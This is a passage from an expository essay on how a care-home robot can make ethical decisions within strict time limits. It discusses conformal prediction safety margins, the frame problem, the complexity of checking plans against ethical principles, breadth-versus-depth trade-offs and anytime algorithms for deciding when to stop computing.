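Conformal prediction is a method for calculating a margin from past errors, and Waldner and colleagues suggest it as a next step. The designer picks a coverage rate, which is the share of new cases in which the truth should fall inside the margin. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, describe the standard procedure for predicted paths:

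1. Record *N* paths that played no part in training the forecaster.
2. For each one, find the greatest distance between the predicted and the actual position at any moment.
3. Sort these errors from smallest to largest.
4. Choose the share of misses to accept, α, and take the *k*th smallest error as the margin, where *k* = (*N* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 99 recorded walks and an accepted miss rate of 10%, *k* = 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th smallest error is 0.6 metres, the robot allows for each person being anywhere within 0.6 metres of the predicted path. The method guarantees coverage of at least 90%, averaged over possible recordings and new walks. The guarantee holds even if the forecaster is bad, but the margin will be wider. But 99.99% coverage requires at least 9,999 recordings, because with fewer, *k* is larger than *N* and there is no error to use as the margin.

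*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a robot arm that works next to a person. The system uses cameras to predict where 13 of the person's joints will be over the next 0.4 seconds, and draws a sphere around each predicted position. A safety filter lets the arm continue only if it could stop before touching any region the person might occupy. The usual alternative, reachability analysis, covers everywhere the person could reach at a top speed of 2 metres per second, a figure taken from an industrial safety standard. The calibrated regions had a median volume 7.6 times smaller, so the arm makes fewer unnecessary stops.

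In recordings of human movement, joints fell outside their spheres 1.6 times in 10,000, slightly more often than the intended rate of 1 in 10,000. The researchers had calibrated the system on one person and tested it on another, which may explain the difference. The rate is for one joint at one moment, and each forecast contains 130 such predictions. The researchers estimated that up to 1.3% of whole forecasts missed at least one joint. A version calibrated to cover the whole forecast reduced this to less than 0.05%, but the median volume of its regions was more than four times as large.

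Most forecast errors are harmless because the robot's arm is not near the person. To estimate how often an error would be dangerous, Thumm and colleagues placed the failed forecasts around a simulated robot 265 billion times. In four cases, the filter wrongly approved a movement that led to contact. This happened in 24,722 cases when they assumed that the errors followed a bell curve instead of calibrating the margins. Based on the four cases, they calculated with 99.999% confidence that the system would cause less than one dangerous failure per million hours. The calculation assumes that people move as they did in the recordings and are in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes of each hour.

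A complete forecast took about 66 milliseconds, including 45 to check whether the camera images and movements looked unfamiliar. The team also tested the system on a real robot arm, which always stopped before the operator could reach it, but they don't report how many tests they ran.

The stairwell robot would also need bounds on the outcomes of its own actions. Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, calculated such bounds for a learned world model. In one simulated task, an arm had to carry a cube without raising its gripper above 9 centimetres. The gripper stayed within the limit in 94% of runs when the planner used the bounds, and in only 25% to 31% when the planner included the limit but treated its forecasts as accurate.

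Each step took 0.36 seconds, about a hundredth of a second longer than without the bounds. The tasks and planners differ too much to compare this directly with the 12.5 seconds in the legal experiment, but planning with a world model evidently doesn't have to take that long. The bounds get wider as plans get longer. To keep the risk of any miss in a ten-step plan below 10%, the planner allows only 1% per step. Nath and colleagues also tested a planner on real robot arms, but without the bounds, so their safety results come only from simulation.

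Designers can apply the method to the verdict as well as to the forecast. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) uses it to set how high the predicted chance of a spill must be before a robot handling a bottle switches to a backup controller. Designers still have to define a spill before they can count errors, so calibration doesn't settle how to interpret a rule.

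### When the coverage rate stops holding

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the new case and the recorded ones could swap places without changing the probabilities, as if they had all come from the same source in random order. *When Environments Shift* (2026) lists traffic density, visibility and social norms among the changes that can break this assumption on the road. In a care home, a designer might record staff walking during the day and then use the resulting margin for residents at night. The designer could still calculate a coverage rate but would have no reason to trust it.

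The robot's own behavior can break the assumption, because people react to it. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues simulated a pedestrian who moves away from an approaching car. When they calibrated the margin on pedestrians who weren't influenced by the car, the predicted region almost never contained the pedestrian, against a target of 90%. The pedestrian left the region by getting out of the car's way, so a wrong prediction didn't mean a collision. In a second simulation, with drones, no version of the method led to a collision, though the other drones had been trained to avoid one another. But a robot that has to catch or block somebody needs to know where they will be, so it can't rely on a region that the person has nearly always left.

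Their remedy widens the margin by the largest change in people's paths that a new robot plan could cause. This kept coverage at the target, with a margin of about 0.78 metres instead of 0.54. The method requires designers to know a limit on how strongly people react and to start with a margin that is already safe. The researchers also collected 1,000 new simulated runs after each change of plan, which is easy in a simulator but hardly possible with real residents.

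Even if exchangeability holds, the coverage rate is an average. Suppose that 90 of a home's 100 residents walk steadily and the other 10 shuffle and turn without warning. If all of them walk equally often, a margin could cover every walk by the first group and none by the second and still have 90% coverage. Those ten residents are probably also the most likely to fall. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) similarly criticizes treating all situations as equally uncertain, which makes robots too cautious in easy cases and not cautious enough in dangerous ones.

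According to *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026), existing conformal methods in robotics calibrate uncertainty without regard to the robot's state, action or observations. Thumm and colleagues and Nath and colleagues partly avoid this by widening the bounds whenever their models predict a larger error, which helps only if the models predict larger errors in the difficult cases. Designers could instead calibrate a separate margin for people who shuffle, but they would need at least 9,999 recordings of such people walking to reach the 99.99% coverage that Thumm and colleagues aimed for.

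## Why a complete moral forecast cannot finish in time

A safety margin allows for errors in the outcomes a robot forecasts, but not for outcomes it never considered. In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), the philosopher Daniel Dennett used a story about robots and a bomb to show how hard it is to consider enough outcomes without considering too many.

### Three robots and a bomb

Dennett's first robot, R1, learned that its spare battery was in a room with a time bomb. The battery was on a wagon, so R1 pulled the wagon out of the room before the bomb went off. The bomb was on the wagon too, and R1 had not worked out that pulling the wagon would also bring out the bomb.

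Conscious Entities' *Global workspace beats frame problem* (2010) summarises what happened to the other two robots. One tried to work out everything that pulling the wagon would imply, and was still working when the bomb exploded. The designers built the last robot to ignore irrelevant implications, but it also ran out of time because there were so many to identify.

The story illustrates the frame problem. In its original, narrow form, the problem is that programs that reason in formal logic need statements about what an action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes. Philosophers took up a broader version. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* quotes Dennett, who asks how a creature with many beliefs can keep them "roughly faithful to the world" when it acts, and Jerry Fodor, who asks how a program determines which beliefs to re-evaluate. *Cognition in Context*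 (Wheeler 2008) describes the problem as explaining how a system without magical powers can be sensitive to what is relevant in its current context.

A physics simulator would avoid R1's mistake if its model included the bomb, because it moves everything on the wagon along with the wagon. But somebody has to decide what the model includes. The e-puck's designers decided in advance, and limited the engine to positions, collisions and one hole. In a care home, blocking a resident's way might make her spill hot tea, miss a phone call or step back onto somebody's foot. The robot has to ignore most of these possibilities without spending time on each, and still notice the tea if she is carrying some.

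### How fast the number of plans grows

Even a robot that knew exactly what was relevant could have too many plans to compare. In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Stenseke (2023) counts them under generous assumptions. He supposes that the agent can consult an oracle that returns the moral value of any plan in a single step, so the agent doesn't have to compute any forecasts itself.

To choose one action out of *n*, the agent consults the oracle *n* times. If it can combine actions, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations. Their order can matter too: a robot that calls out before stepping into somebody's path may stop them, while one that steps in first may startle them. The number of ordered plans, using each action at most once, is

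*n*!/(*n* − 1)! + *n*!/(*n* − 2)! + … + *n*!/0!

For four actions, this gives 4 + 12 + 24 + 24 = 64. In the last column of the table, a simulator that runs 60 rollouts a second replaces the oracle. The e-puck's engine tested destinations at the same rate.

| Actions available | Combinations | Ordered plans | Time to simulate every ordered plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 64 | 1.1 seconds |
| 5 | 31 | 325 | 5.4 seconds |
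| 7 | 127 | 13,699 | 3.8 minutes |
| 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 | 1.9 days |

In the 1.5 seconds available at the stairwell, this simulator could run 90 rollouts, enough for every ordering of four actions but not of five. A computer a thousand times faster could run 90,000, enough for eight actions but not nine.

The count leaves out some of the difficulty. Stenseke points out that it assumes the world stays still while the agent computes, and that real surroundings may offer infinitely many actions. For example, a robot can step 10 centimetres to the left, or 11, and then step again. But a well-designed planner doesn't have to simulate every ordering separately. If leaving the room makes a rescue impossible, it can discard all the plans that begin that way together.

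### Forecasts with uncertain causes and hidden facts

Computer scientists describe how hard a problem is by how the time or memory needed to solve it grows with the size of the input. They group problems into classes, six of which matter here.

| Class | Meaning |
|---|---|
| P | Some method solves every case in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, such as *n*² or *n*³ |
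| NP | A computer can check the evidence for a "yes" answer that quickly, but may need far longer to find it |
| NP-hard | At least as hard as every problem in NP |
| co-NP-complete | The hardest problems for which a "no" answer is quick to check, for instance from one counterexample |
| PSPACE-complete | The hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory limited to a fixed power of the input size, however long it takes |
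| Undecidable | No program can answer every case correctly, even with unlimited time and memory |

A problem is usually called tractable if some method solves it within the time limit for P. Nearly all computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no method can solve every case of an NP-hard problem within that limit.

A robot without an oracle has to infer what will happen from uncertain causes. It can do this with a Bayesian network, a diagram of which facts directly influence which others, with a probability for each influence. Stenseke's example has eight yes-or-no facts about a runaway trolley, including whether it is raining, whether the operators are stressed and whether somebody pulls the lever. These facts have 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations, and forty such facts would have more than a trillion.

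Calculating an exact probability in an arbitrary Bayesian network is NP-hard. Approximating it to a guaranteed accuracy is also NP-hard, so a robot can't always avoid the problem by accepting a rougher answer. But some networks are much easier. If the facts form a chain in which each depends only on the one before, the number of steps grows in proportion to *nv*², where *n* is the number of facts and *v* the number of values each can take. For forty yes-or-no facts, that is on the order of 40 × 2² = 160 steps, compared with about a trillion to go through every combination.

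Approximation also becomes tractable if the network contains no probabilities close to zero. This condition is hard for an ethical robot to meet, because the events it most needs to foresee, such as a fatal fall, are often very unlikely. A designer could instead delete links until the network is simple enough, but Stenseke warns that the simplified network may misrepresent what causes what.

Some facts are hidden from the robot, such as whether a resident intends to take the stairs, so its plan has to specify what to do after each sequence of observations it might make. Suppose the robot chooses between two actions at each step and then makes one of two possible observations. A three-step plan has 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 points at which the robot must choose an action, so there are 2⁷ = 128 possible plans. With five steps, there are 31 such points and about 2.1 billion possible plans.

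Good planning programs don't go through all of these, but no known method is fast in every case. The standard model of such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process. Finding the best plan for one is PSPACE-complete if the number of steps is finite, and undecidable if the plan has no end.

Stenseke also describes a nursery with more children than babysitters. While nobody is watching a child, information about the child goes out of date, and the child may get into mischief. A care robot that can watch only one of several residents at a time faces the same problem. Deciding whom to watch is PSPACE-hard in general, or at least as hard as the problems in the PSPACE-complete row. No efficient method can guarantee even a result reasonably close to the best one.

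Stenseke concludes from results like these that perfect moral machines are impossible. This follows if "perfect" means finding the best action in every possible situation. We can't infer from it how often a robot with a narrower job would choose badly.

### Are rules cheaper than consequences?

Applying a rule seems much easier than comparing every possible future. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019) tested this idea mathematically in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*. They represented a plan as a list of actions, gave each action and each resulting fact a number for how good or bad it is, and worked out how hard it is to check a finished plan against six ethical principles.

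They illustrated the principles with two well-known dilemmas. In the first, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley from five people onto another track, where it kills one person. In the second, pushing a man off a footbridge kills him but stops the trolley before it reaches the five.

| Principle | What makes a plan permissible | Difficulty of checking | Pull the lever? | Push the man? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
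| Deontology | None of its actions is bad in itself | In P | Yes | No |
| Utilitarianism | No other plan leads to a better final outcome | PSPACE-complete | Yes | Yes |
| Do no harm | Leaving out some of its actions would not have avoided any resulting harm | co-NP-complete | No | No |
| Asimov's first law | No other plan would have avoided any resulting harm | PSPACE-complete | No | No |
| No harm as a means | No resulting harm is a means to the goal | co-NP-complete | Yes | No |
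| Double effect | Its actions and goals are acceptable, harm is not a means, and the good outweighs the bad | co-NP-complete | Yes | No |

Under Asimov's law, doing nothing is also forbidden in both dilemmas, so the robot has no permissible plan at all.

A program can check a plan against deontology by reading through its actions once, but to check it against utilitarianism, the program has to find out whether any other plan would end better. The do-no-harm principle requires the program to consider what would have happened without each subset of the plan's actions. Suppose a robot spills water and also leaves a mop on the floor, and either alone would make a resident fall. Leaving out one action doesn't prevent the fall, but leaving out both does, so checking the actions one at a time would miss the harm. A plan with 20 actions has 2²⁰ subsets, just over a million.

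Stenseke reports the same pattern in the team's 2020 journal article, but Reynolds (2005), in *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, found hedonism to be less complex than consequentialism and deontology, which had equivalent complexity. The two analyses don't necessarily contradict each other, because the difficulty of satisfying an ethical theory depends on how each analysis defines satisfying it.

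In the analysis by Lindner and colleagues, applying deontology takes little computation because somebody has already judged every action, so the program doesn't have to work out why an action is wrong. They assigned −1 to pushing the man and 0 to pulling the lever. If they had also assigned −1 to pulling the lever, the program would have forbidden it just as quickly.

According to Stenseke, a rule of the form "in situation X, do Y" works only if the robot recognises X correctly and if Y is appropriate in every instance of X. The robot can then look up its action in a table, which takes a fixed amount of time however many situations there are. But the designers must first fill in the table, and if a situation consists of just 30 yes-or-no facts, that means 2³⁰ entries, more than a billion, unless they can find general rules that each cover many entries.

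Recognising the situation also takes time. The robot arm that had to obey laws spent hundreds of times longer planning each push, including forecasting the relevant facts, than applying its rules to those facts.

A robot that only has to avoid forbidden actions can save time by standing still, if that is allowed. Stenseke notes that doing nothing may be the best way for a machine to follow "do not harm others". But a duty to prevent a fall requires the robot to find a plan that works, which is PSPACE-complete for many kinds of planning. So rules take less computation at run time when people have already made the moral judgments and the rule concerns the action itself rather than its effects or a goal it must achieve.

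Some evidence suggests that people also find rules easier. In an experiment Stenseke cites, an extra mental task slowed people's utilitarian judgements but not their other judgements. He adds that this doesn't prove that deontology, as a theory, requires less computation.

### More people or a longer horizon

A robot that can't forecast everything has to choose what to leave out. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, divide this choice into two parts. Breadth, *b*, is the number of parties that the robot represents separately plus the number of direct influences between them. Depth, *H*, is the number of steps it looks ahead. Their basic model of the computing cost is

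cost = α*b* + β*bH*ᵖ

The first term is the cost of representing the parties and their relationships, and the second is the cost of simulating them. The constants α and β depend on the system, and *p*, which is at least 1, sets how steeply the cost rises with depth. If the robot can afford a total cost of *B*, the furthest it can look is

*H* = (*B*/(β*b*) − α/β)^(1/*p*)

When representation uses only a small part of the budget, the horizon *H* is roughly proportional to 1/*b*^(1/*p*), where *b* is the breadth. If *p* = 1, doubling the breadth halves the horizon.

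Breadth can grow much faster than the number of people. If everybody in a group of *n* influences everybody else, the group contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. The table uses a budget of 1,000 and sets α, β and *p* to 1, which are illustrative values.

| People | Breadth if nobody influences anybody | Steps ahead | Breadth if everybody influences everybody | Steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 249 | 10 | 99 |
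| 10 | 10 | 99 | 55 | 17 |
| 20 | 20 | 49 | 210 | 3 |

With five times as many people, the robot can look about a fifth as far ahead if the people don't influence one another, and about a thirtieth as far if they all do. A robot that ignores interactions can predict much further ahead, but it will miss people stepping aside for one another, which the cafeteria robot had to predict to get through the crowd.

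The formula leaves out the computation needed to search through alternative plans, which Kanwal and colleagues acknowledge can grow exponentially, so it underestimates the total. It may overestimate the effect of adding people, at least over a small range, since one of the joint predictors of road users slowed down very little as their number increased. Nobody has yet fitted the formula's constants to a robot.

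### When a short horizon reverses the choice

Kanwal and colleagues illustrate the effect of depth with a simulated social network of five accounts: two extremists, two moderates and a connector who links them. A moderator can sanction some of the accounts. A sanction immediately makes an account less polarised but also causes resentment, which spreads through the network and fades by only 5% per step. The table shows the total welfare the moderator would predict for each option, where numbers closer to zero are better.

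| Steps considered | Sanction nobody | Sanction the extremists | Sanction the extremists and the connector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.765 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −1.304 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −1.348 | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A moderator who looks 2 steps ahead sanctions the connector as well, because this quickly stops polarisation from spreading. After 10 steps, about 60% of the original resentment remains, and the connector has been passing it on to everybody. A moderator who looks 10 steps ahead therefore decides against sanctioning the connector. The two moderators have the same values and a perfect model of the network, so they disagree only because one looks further ahead.

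Too little breadth can lead to the same mistake. If the moderator treats the extremists and the connector as one group, it can't sanction the extremists alone, however far ahead it looks. Grouping the two extremists together and the two moderates together does no harm, as long as the connector stays separate. So a robot can save computing time by grouping people, but it faces the frame problem again because it must already know which differences don't matter.

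The example proves that a short horizon can reverse a choice, but it doesn't show that this happens often. Kanwal and colleagues picked the numbers to demonstrate the effect, and some other numbers would not produce a reversal.

They also use breadth and depth to compare ethical theories. In their scheme, an agent following act utilitarianism considers many parties to a moderate depth, while one following contractualism, which permits only plans that nobody could reasonably object to, considers few parties in great depth. Deontology shortens the search by excluding plans, and care ethics concentrates it on close relationships. Virtue ethics has a depth of zero because the agent acts from dispositions it learned earlier.

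They rightly call this mapping a caricature. It also isn't neutral between the theories, because the framework defines the true moral value of a plan as a sum of welfare over time and treats each theory as a way to approximate the best plan with limited resources. A deontologist who thinks it wrong to push the man off the footbridge isn't trying to approximate that sum, and would still object if computing power were unlimited.

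### Hard in general, easy in the kitchen

The complexity results describe how computing time grows in the worst cases, so they may not apply to the cases a robot meets. Stenseke acknowledges that intractability is no great concern if the input is certain to stay small. For some hard problems, the time grows very quickly with only one part of the input. For instance, it can grow very quickly with the number of people who interact but slowly with the size of the building. A method in P can also be too slow to use, for example if it takes *n*¹⁰⁰ steps.

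The e-puck and NAO robots support this reply, because each chose from a short list of options without having to solve a general planning problem. A designer who knows that a robot will work in one corridor, with a few residents and a few possible actions, can measure how long the forecast takes instead of relying on its complexity class.

But somebody had made these problems small. If a designer removes the option of calling a carer, the robot decides sooner but may let somebody fall whom a carer could have caught. Approximation has a similar difficulty. Stenseke imagines a dilemma in which the best solution has a moral value of 100 and the best available approximation has only 50. A mathematician can prove a limit on how far an approximation is from the best solution, but we still have to judge whether the difference is morally acceptable. A quick approximation is probably fine if the difference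 is a bruise, but much harder to accept if it is a death.

### A standard of rightness or a way to decide

Another reply is that consequentialism never required anyone to compare all possible outcomes before acting. It may only set a standard for whether actions are right or wrong, and leave open how people should decide what to do. Stenseke cites the philosopher Eugene Bales (1971) for this distinction, and notes that classic consequentialists such as Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick also treated their principle as a standard.

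Drivers who stop at a red light don't calculate whether stopping will have the best consequences this time. A consequentialist can still approve of the habit, because a city where drivers stop at red lights has fewer deaths than one where each driver makes the calculation. By the same reasoning, a robot that follows a simple rule could do more good than one that tries to compare every possible future and runs out of time.

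This is a good defence of consequentialism as a theory, and engineers can put it to use. With no deadline to meet, they can run two decision procedures through thousands of simulated emergencies and keep the one that leads to less harm. The robot then applies that procedure, including any rule for when to stop thinking. It will sometimes choose an action that is wrong by the consequentialist standard, and it usually won't be able to tell when it has.

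Anyone who gives this reply also accepts Stenseke's main point, that the standard can't guide each decision directly. He asks what moral theorising is for if it can't inform decisions in practice. A reasonable answer is that it can help the engineers choose between procedures, but only if they can estimate which procedure has better consequences.

### Consequences beyond any forecast

James Lenman (2000), whom Stenseke cites on the limits of what consequentialists can know, gives a reason to doubt that anybody can make a complete moral forecast. The effects of an action continue indefinitely, and we can foresee only a tiny part of them. If a carer stops to help a resident whom the robot has blocked, she may get home ten minutes later. That could change when she conceives a child, and therefore which child is born and what that child and all its descendants do. Nobody can know whether those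 effects will be good or bad overall, and they may be far larger than the harm of a fall.

Missing information is a separate problem from computational complexity. A faster computer would help a robot compare more plans, but it can't supply information that nobody has. Small errors can also grow until a forecast is useless. If an error of one millimetre doubles every second, it exceeds a metre after ten seconds, and measuring a thousand times more precisely would delay that by only about ten seconds.

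Lenman's argument is a problem for the reply that consequentialism is only a standard. If the standard covers all consequences for all time, engineers can't use it to choose between decision procedures either, because they don't know the procedures' long-run effects. *Bounded Morality* avoids the problem by giving later welfare less weight. In its example, each step counts for 90% as much as the one before, so welfare 50 steps ahead gets about half a percent of its original weight. This discounting keeps the sum finite, but it is a moral assumption, since a broken hip hurts just as much if it happens later.

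Many consequentialists answer that the unknowable effects cancel out in expectation. We have no more reason to expect a disaster in 200 years if we save somebody from a fall than if we let them fall, so we should decide by the effects we can foresee. Critics object that having no evidence either way is different from having evidence that the chances are equal. The consequentialist answer still seems the more sensible guide for a robot at a stairwell, because the alternative is to treat preventing a fall as no better a choice than allowing it.

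But it applies only to effects that nobody can predict. The resident's loss of trust after three needless interventions lies well beyond a ten-second horizon, but her carers could have predicted it. The robot has no time to work this out while she is walking towards the stairs, but its designers could study the question for months before the robot starts work.

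## Deciding how long to think

The robot at the stairwell has about 1.5 seconds to compute, but it shouldn't necessarily use all of them. Each extra tenth of a second makes it more likely to choose well, but also more likely to act too late, because its estimate of the deadline may be wrong. Russell and Subramanian (1995) point out that perfectly rational agents, which would take the best action at every instant given what they had observed, don't exist in non-trivial environments, because computing which action to take takes time. A real robot needs a program that produces a usable answer early, and a rule for when to stop improving that answer.

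### Programs that can stop at any moment

Until the e-puck's engine finished a pass, it gave the robot nothing new to act on. In *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, Dean and Boddy (1988) coined the name "anytime algorithms" for programs that avoid this problem. An anytime algorithm returns an answer whenever the robot stops it, its answers improve with time in a well-behaved way, and the robot can suspend and resume it with almost no overhead.

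In one example, a robot works beside a conveyor belt. Objects come out from behind a partition at irregular intervals, and the robot must classify and deal with each one before it reaches the end of the belt. The longer the robot analyses an object's image, the more likely it is to classify the object correctly. But several objects may arrive together, or the belt may speed up, so the robot has to be ready to decide early.

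A performance profile is a curve that shows how good the answer is likely to be after each amount of computing time. The e-puck's engine has a one-shot profile, because it gives no answer until its pass ends and then gives the complete answer. A program that tests actions one by one and keeps the best so far has diminishing returns. If the actions' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of *k* randomly chosen actions scores *k*/(*k* + 1) on average, which is 0.50 after one action, 0.75 after three and 0.90 after nine.

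An ethical robot's program should check hard constraints before it accepts an action as the best so far. If it compares expected harm first and checks the constraints at the end, the robot may interrupt it while its best answer is a forbidden action.

A robot with several people to think about must also divide its computing time among them. For profiles with diminishing returns, Dean and Boddy give each slice of time to whichever event with a deadline still ahead would gain most from it. If another tenth of a second would raise the chance of helping one resident by 0.05 and another by 0.02, the robot thinks about the first. This produces the most total benefit when the responses don't affect each other. But a resident whose situation is hard to analyse may get no thinking time, so the way the robot divides its time can affect who gets help before it has compared any rescues.

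*Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys the control problems that arise when a system combines several anytime algorithms. A robot that forecasts outcomes and then evaluates them is such a system if it can stop either step early and use the result so far. It must then decide how to divide its time between the two. This would be easy for the robot arm that had to obey laws, because its evaluations took almost no time.

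### When another moment of thinking is worth it

Dean and Boddy show that if all that matters is how soon the robot finishes, it should stop thinking when another second of thought would shorten the action by less than a second. For example, a robot looking for a quicker route to the stairwell should keep looking if 0.1 seconds of search is likely to save 0.3 seconds of driving, but not if it would save only 0.05 seconds.

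Usually it also matters which action the robot picks. *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 2013), a reissue of a 1987 workshop paper, splits the value of a computation into what the result adds to the decision and the drawbacks of the computing itself. These drawbacks include delay and, for a medical program, a doctor's difficulty in following the reasons for a recommendation.

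The value of computation combines the two. Let *U*(*a*, *t*) be the expected value of starting action *a* at time *t*, given what the robot knows now, and *U*′ the same quantity after Δ more seconds of thinking. Then

value of computation = E[max *U*′(*a*, *t* + Δ)] − max *U*(*a*, *t*)

where each maximum is over the available actions and E averages over what the extra thinking might reveal. The robot continues while this is positive and acts once it is zero or negative. Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026), in *Late but Valuable*, cite Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald's work of 1991 for this rule. It implies that thinking is worth nothing if it can't change what the robot does. A robot that is sure it should block the stairwell gains nothing by working out whether the fall would break a wrist or a hip.

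In this example with invented numbers, a robot that thinks for *t* seconds chooses the right action with probability 0.9 − 0.4*e*^(−2*t*). The deadline is equally likely to come at any moment in the next 4 seconds, so the robot acts in time with probability 1 − *t*/4. It succeeds only if its action is both right and in time.

| Thinking time | Chance of being right | Chance of being in time | Chance of both |
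|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 s | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| 0.62 s | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| 1 s | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 2 s | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

After 0.25 seconds, thinking for another tenth of a second raises the robot's chance of success from 0.62 to 0.64, so it should continue. After 1 second, another tenth lowers the chance from 0.63 to 0.62, although the robot's choice is still improving. The best time to stop is after about 0.62 seconds. A robot that thinks for 2 seconds does worse than one that acts on its first guess.

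A nearer deadline moves the best stopping time earlier. The next table replaces the 4 in the formula with other values.

| Latest possible deadline | Best thinking time | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 8 s | 0.95 s | 0.74 |
| 4 s | 0.62 s | 0.66 |
| 2 s | 0.33 s | 0.58 |
| 1 s | 0.11 s | 0.52 |

If the latest possible deadline is 0.625 seconds away or less, thinking never improves the robot's chance of success, so it should act at once. The calculation multiplies the chance of judging correctly by the chance of acting in time, which is correct only if the two are independent. If the emergencies that leave the least time are also the hardest to judge, the true chance of success is higher than the tables show, because the robot would have misjudged many of the cases where it acts too late.

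### When other people bear the cost of delay

When a robot thinks for too long, the harm usually falls on people who never agreed to the delay, whereas a chess program that thinks for too long loses its own game. The robot's designers therefore need to set a penalty for each second of thinking that reflects its effect on other people.

*Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (Horvitz and Rutledge 2013, first published in 1991) describes Protos, a program for emergency medicine that decided how long to analyse a patient's symptoms before recommending a treatment. It measured the harm of delay in micromorts, which are one-in-a-million chances of immediate, painless death. To set this number, Horvitz and Rutledge would ask somebody to imagine having the emergency and to say what risk of immediate death he would accept in exchange for an instant cure. If he would accept 1% when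 the alternative is treatment now, and 1.5% when it is treatment a minute later, the minute's delay is as bad as a 0.5% risk of death, or 5,000 micromorts.

In one test, the patient had either congestive heart failure or too little blood. Doctors treat the first by removing fluid and the second by adding it, so the wrong choice can kill the patient. Protos recommended treating for heart failure after computing for 115 seconds, when it had proved that further computation could not change its recommendation. Horvitz and Rutledge then entered a much lower blood pressure, which made the value of that treatment decay eight times as fast. Protos now made the same recommendation after 30 seconds, without completing the proof. At the faster rate, the treatment loses 21% of its value in 30 seconds and about 60% in 115 seconds.

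Rutledge supplied the medical expertise for these models, so a doctor judged how much a delay mattered, rather than the patients it would affect. A resident walking towards the stairwell can't say how much a delay would matter to her either. Her carers could discuss this with her beforehand, but they would have to do so for each kind of harm.

Thinking longer can also help one person and harm another. Suppose the robot could use another half second to find a path that avoids bumping into a visitor, but the resident would get closer to the edge in that time. Whether the robot should keep thinking depends on how it weighs the risk to the visitor against the risk to the resident. A robot that minimises the sum of risks may stop thinking earlier or later than one that protects the worst-off person, even if both have the same forecasts.

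Irreversible harm makes mistakes in either direction more serious. Horvitz defines a decision as an irrevocable allocation of a valuable resource, but some first steps commit a robot to less than others. If the stairwell robot uses 0.6 of its 1.2 seconds of driving to move closer while it computes, it can wait until 2.4 seconds instead of 1.8 to decide on the block, and it can still turn back. Moving closer early is worthwhile unless it frightens the resident into stepping the wrong way.

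The robot has to estimate all this before it has finished evaluating. It may not know that a delay of seconds matters until a rollout shows somebody falling. Protos handled a similar problem by starting with the typical harm from delay and adjusting that estimate using quick measurements such as heart rate and blood pressure. A robot could adjust its own estimate using a resident's distance from the stairs. It also needs to update the estimate whenever the best action so far changes, because each action has its own deadline.

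### Thinking about how long to think

Calculating the value of a computation takes time too. The robot could first calculate whether that calculation is worthwhile, but this would also take time, and so on without end. At some point the robot has to stop calculating and follow a rule.

Protos stops the regress after one step. It assumes that it will act after one more round of inference and checks whether that round is worth the delay, including the short time the check itself takes. Horvitz and Rutledge found cases where the estimated value returned to positive after falling to zero, so Protos could stop too early. In other cases, each further step looked worthwhile while the expected outcome kept getting worse. They added versions that look two or more steps ahead, which reduces these errors but takes more computing. *Monitoring the progress of anytime problem-solving* (1996) presents a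 way to monitor an algorithm while accounting for the time monitoring takes and how well the monitor can estimate the quality of the current answer.

The stopping time often needn't be exact. In the illustration, if a robot expects the deadline within 4 seconds but it will come within 2, the robot thinks for 0.62 seconds instead of 0.33, which lowers its chance of success from 0.58 to 0.54. The opposite mistake lowers the chance from 0.66 to 0.64. A rough estimate that takes almost no time may therefore be better than a precise one that takes a tenth of a second.

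Designers can also fix the thinking time in advance. If the latest deadline were 8 seconds away, a budget of 0.62 seconds for every emergency would work nearly as well as the best choice, with a 0.72 chance of success instead of 0.74. If the latest deadline were only 1 second away, the same budget would give a 0.30 chance, compared with 0.52 for the best choice. Dean and Boddy similarly expect procedures with a fixed running time to do well when the available time varies little and other events rarely need attention at the same time.

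A fixed budget is especially risky for a language model that reasons at length before it answers. When Wen and colleagues cut such a model off at a token limit, it scored 0.01, compared with 0.39 for a model that answered without long reasoning. The interrupted model had usually not reached any action, so the snake or the cook kept taking the default action. A chain of reasoning is an anytime algorithm only if someone designs it to contain a usable answer from early on.

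### Learning when to stop

A robot can also learn in training when to stop thinking, so that it has little to calculate when it acts. Schneider and colleagues trained their small language model this way on games that kept running while it thought, with a clock that started slowly and sped up in stages. In Snake, with 100 tokens between moves, the gradual speed-up raised the score on familiar tasks from 0.57 to 0.90.

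They compared the result with two other versions of the same model. One had trained with the game paused while it thought, and the other had a fixed token budget that forced it to answer before each move. The table shows how often each won a version of Frogger it had not trained on, in which a frog must cross a busy road and return to where it started.

| Tokens between moves | Trained with the game paused | Fixed budget | Trained against a quickening clock |
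|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 49% | 97% | 95% |
| 200 | 8% | 28% | 92% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 27% | 88% |
| 50 | 0% | 24% | 69% |

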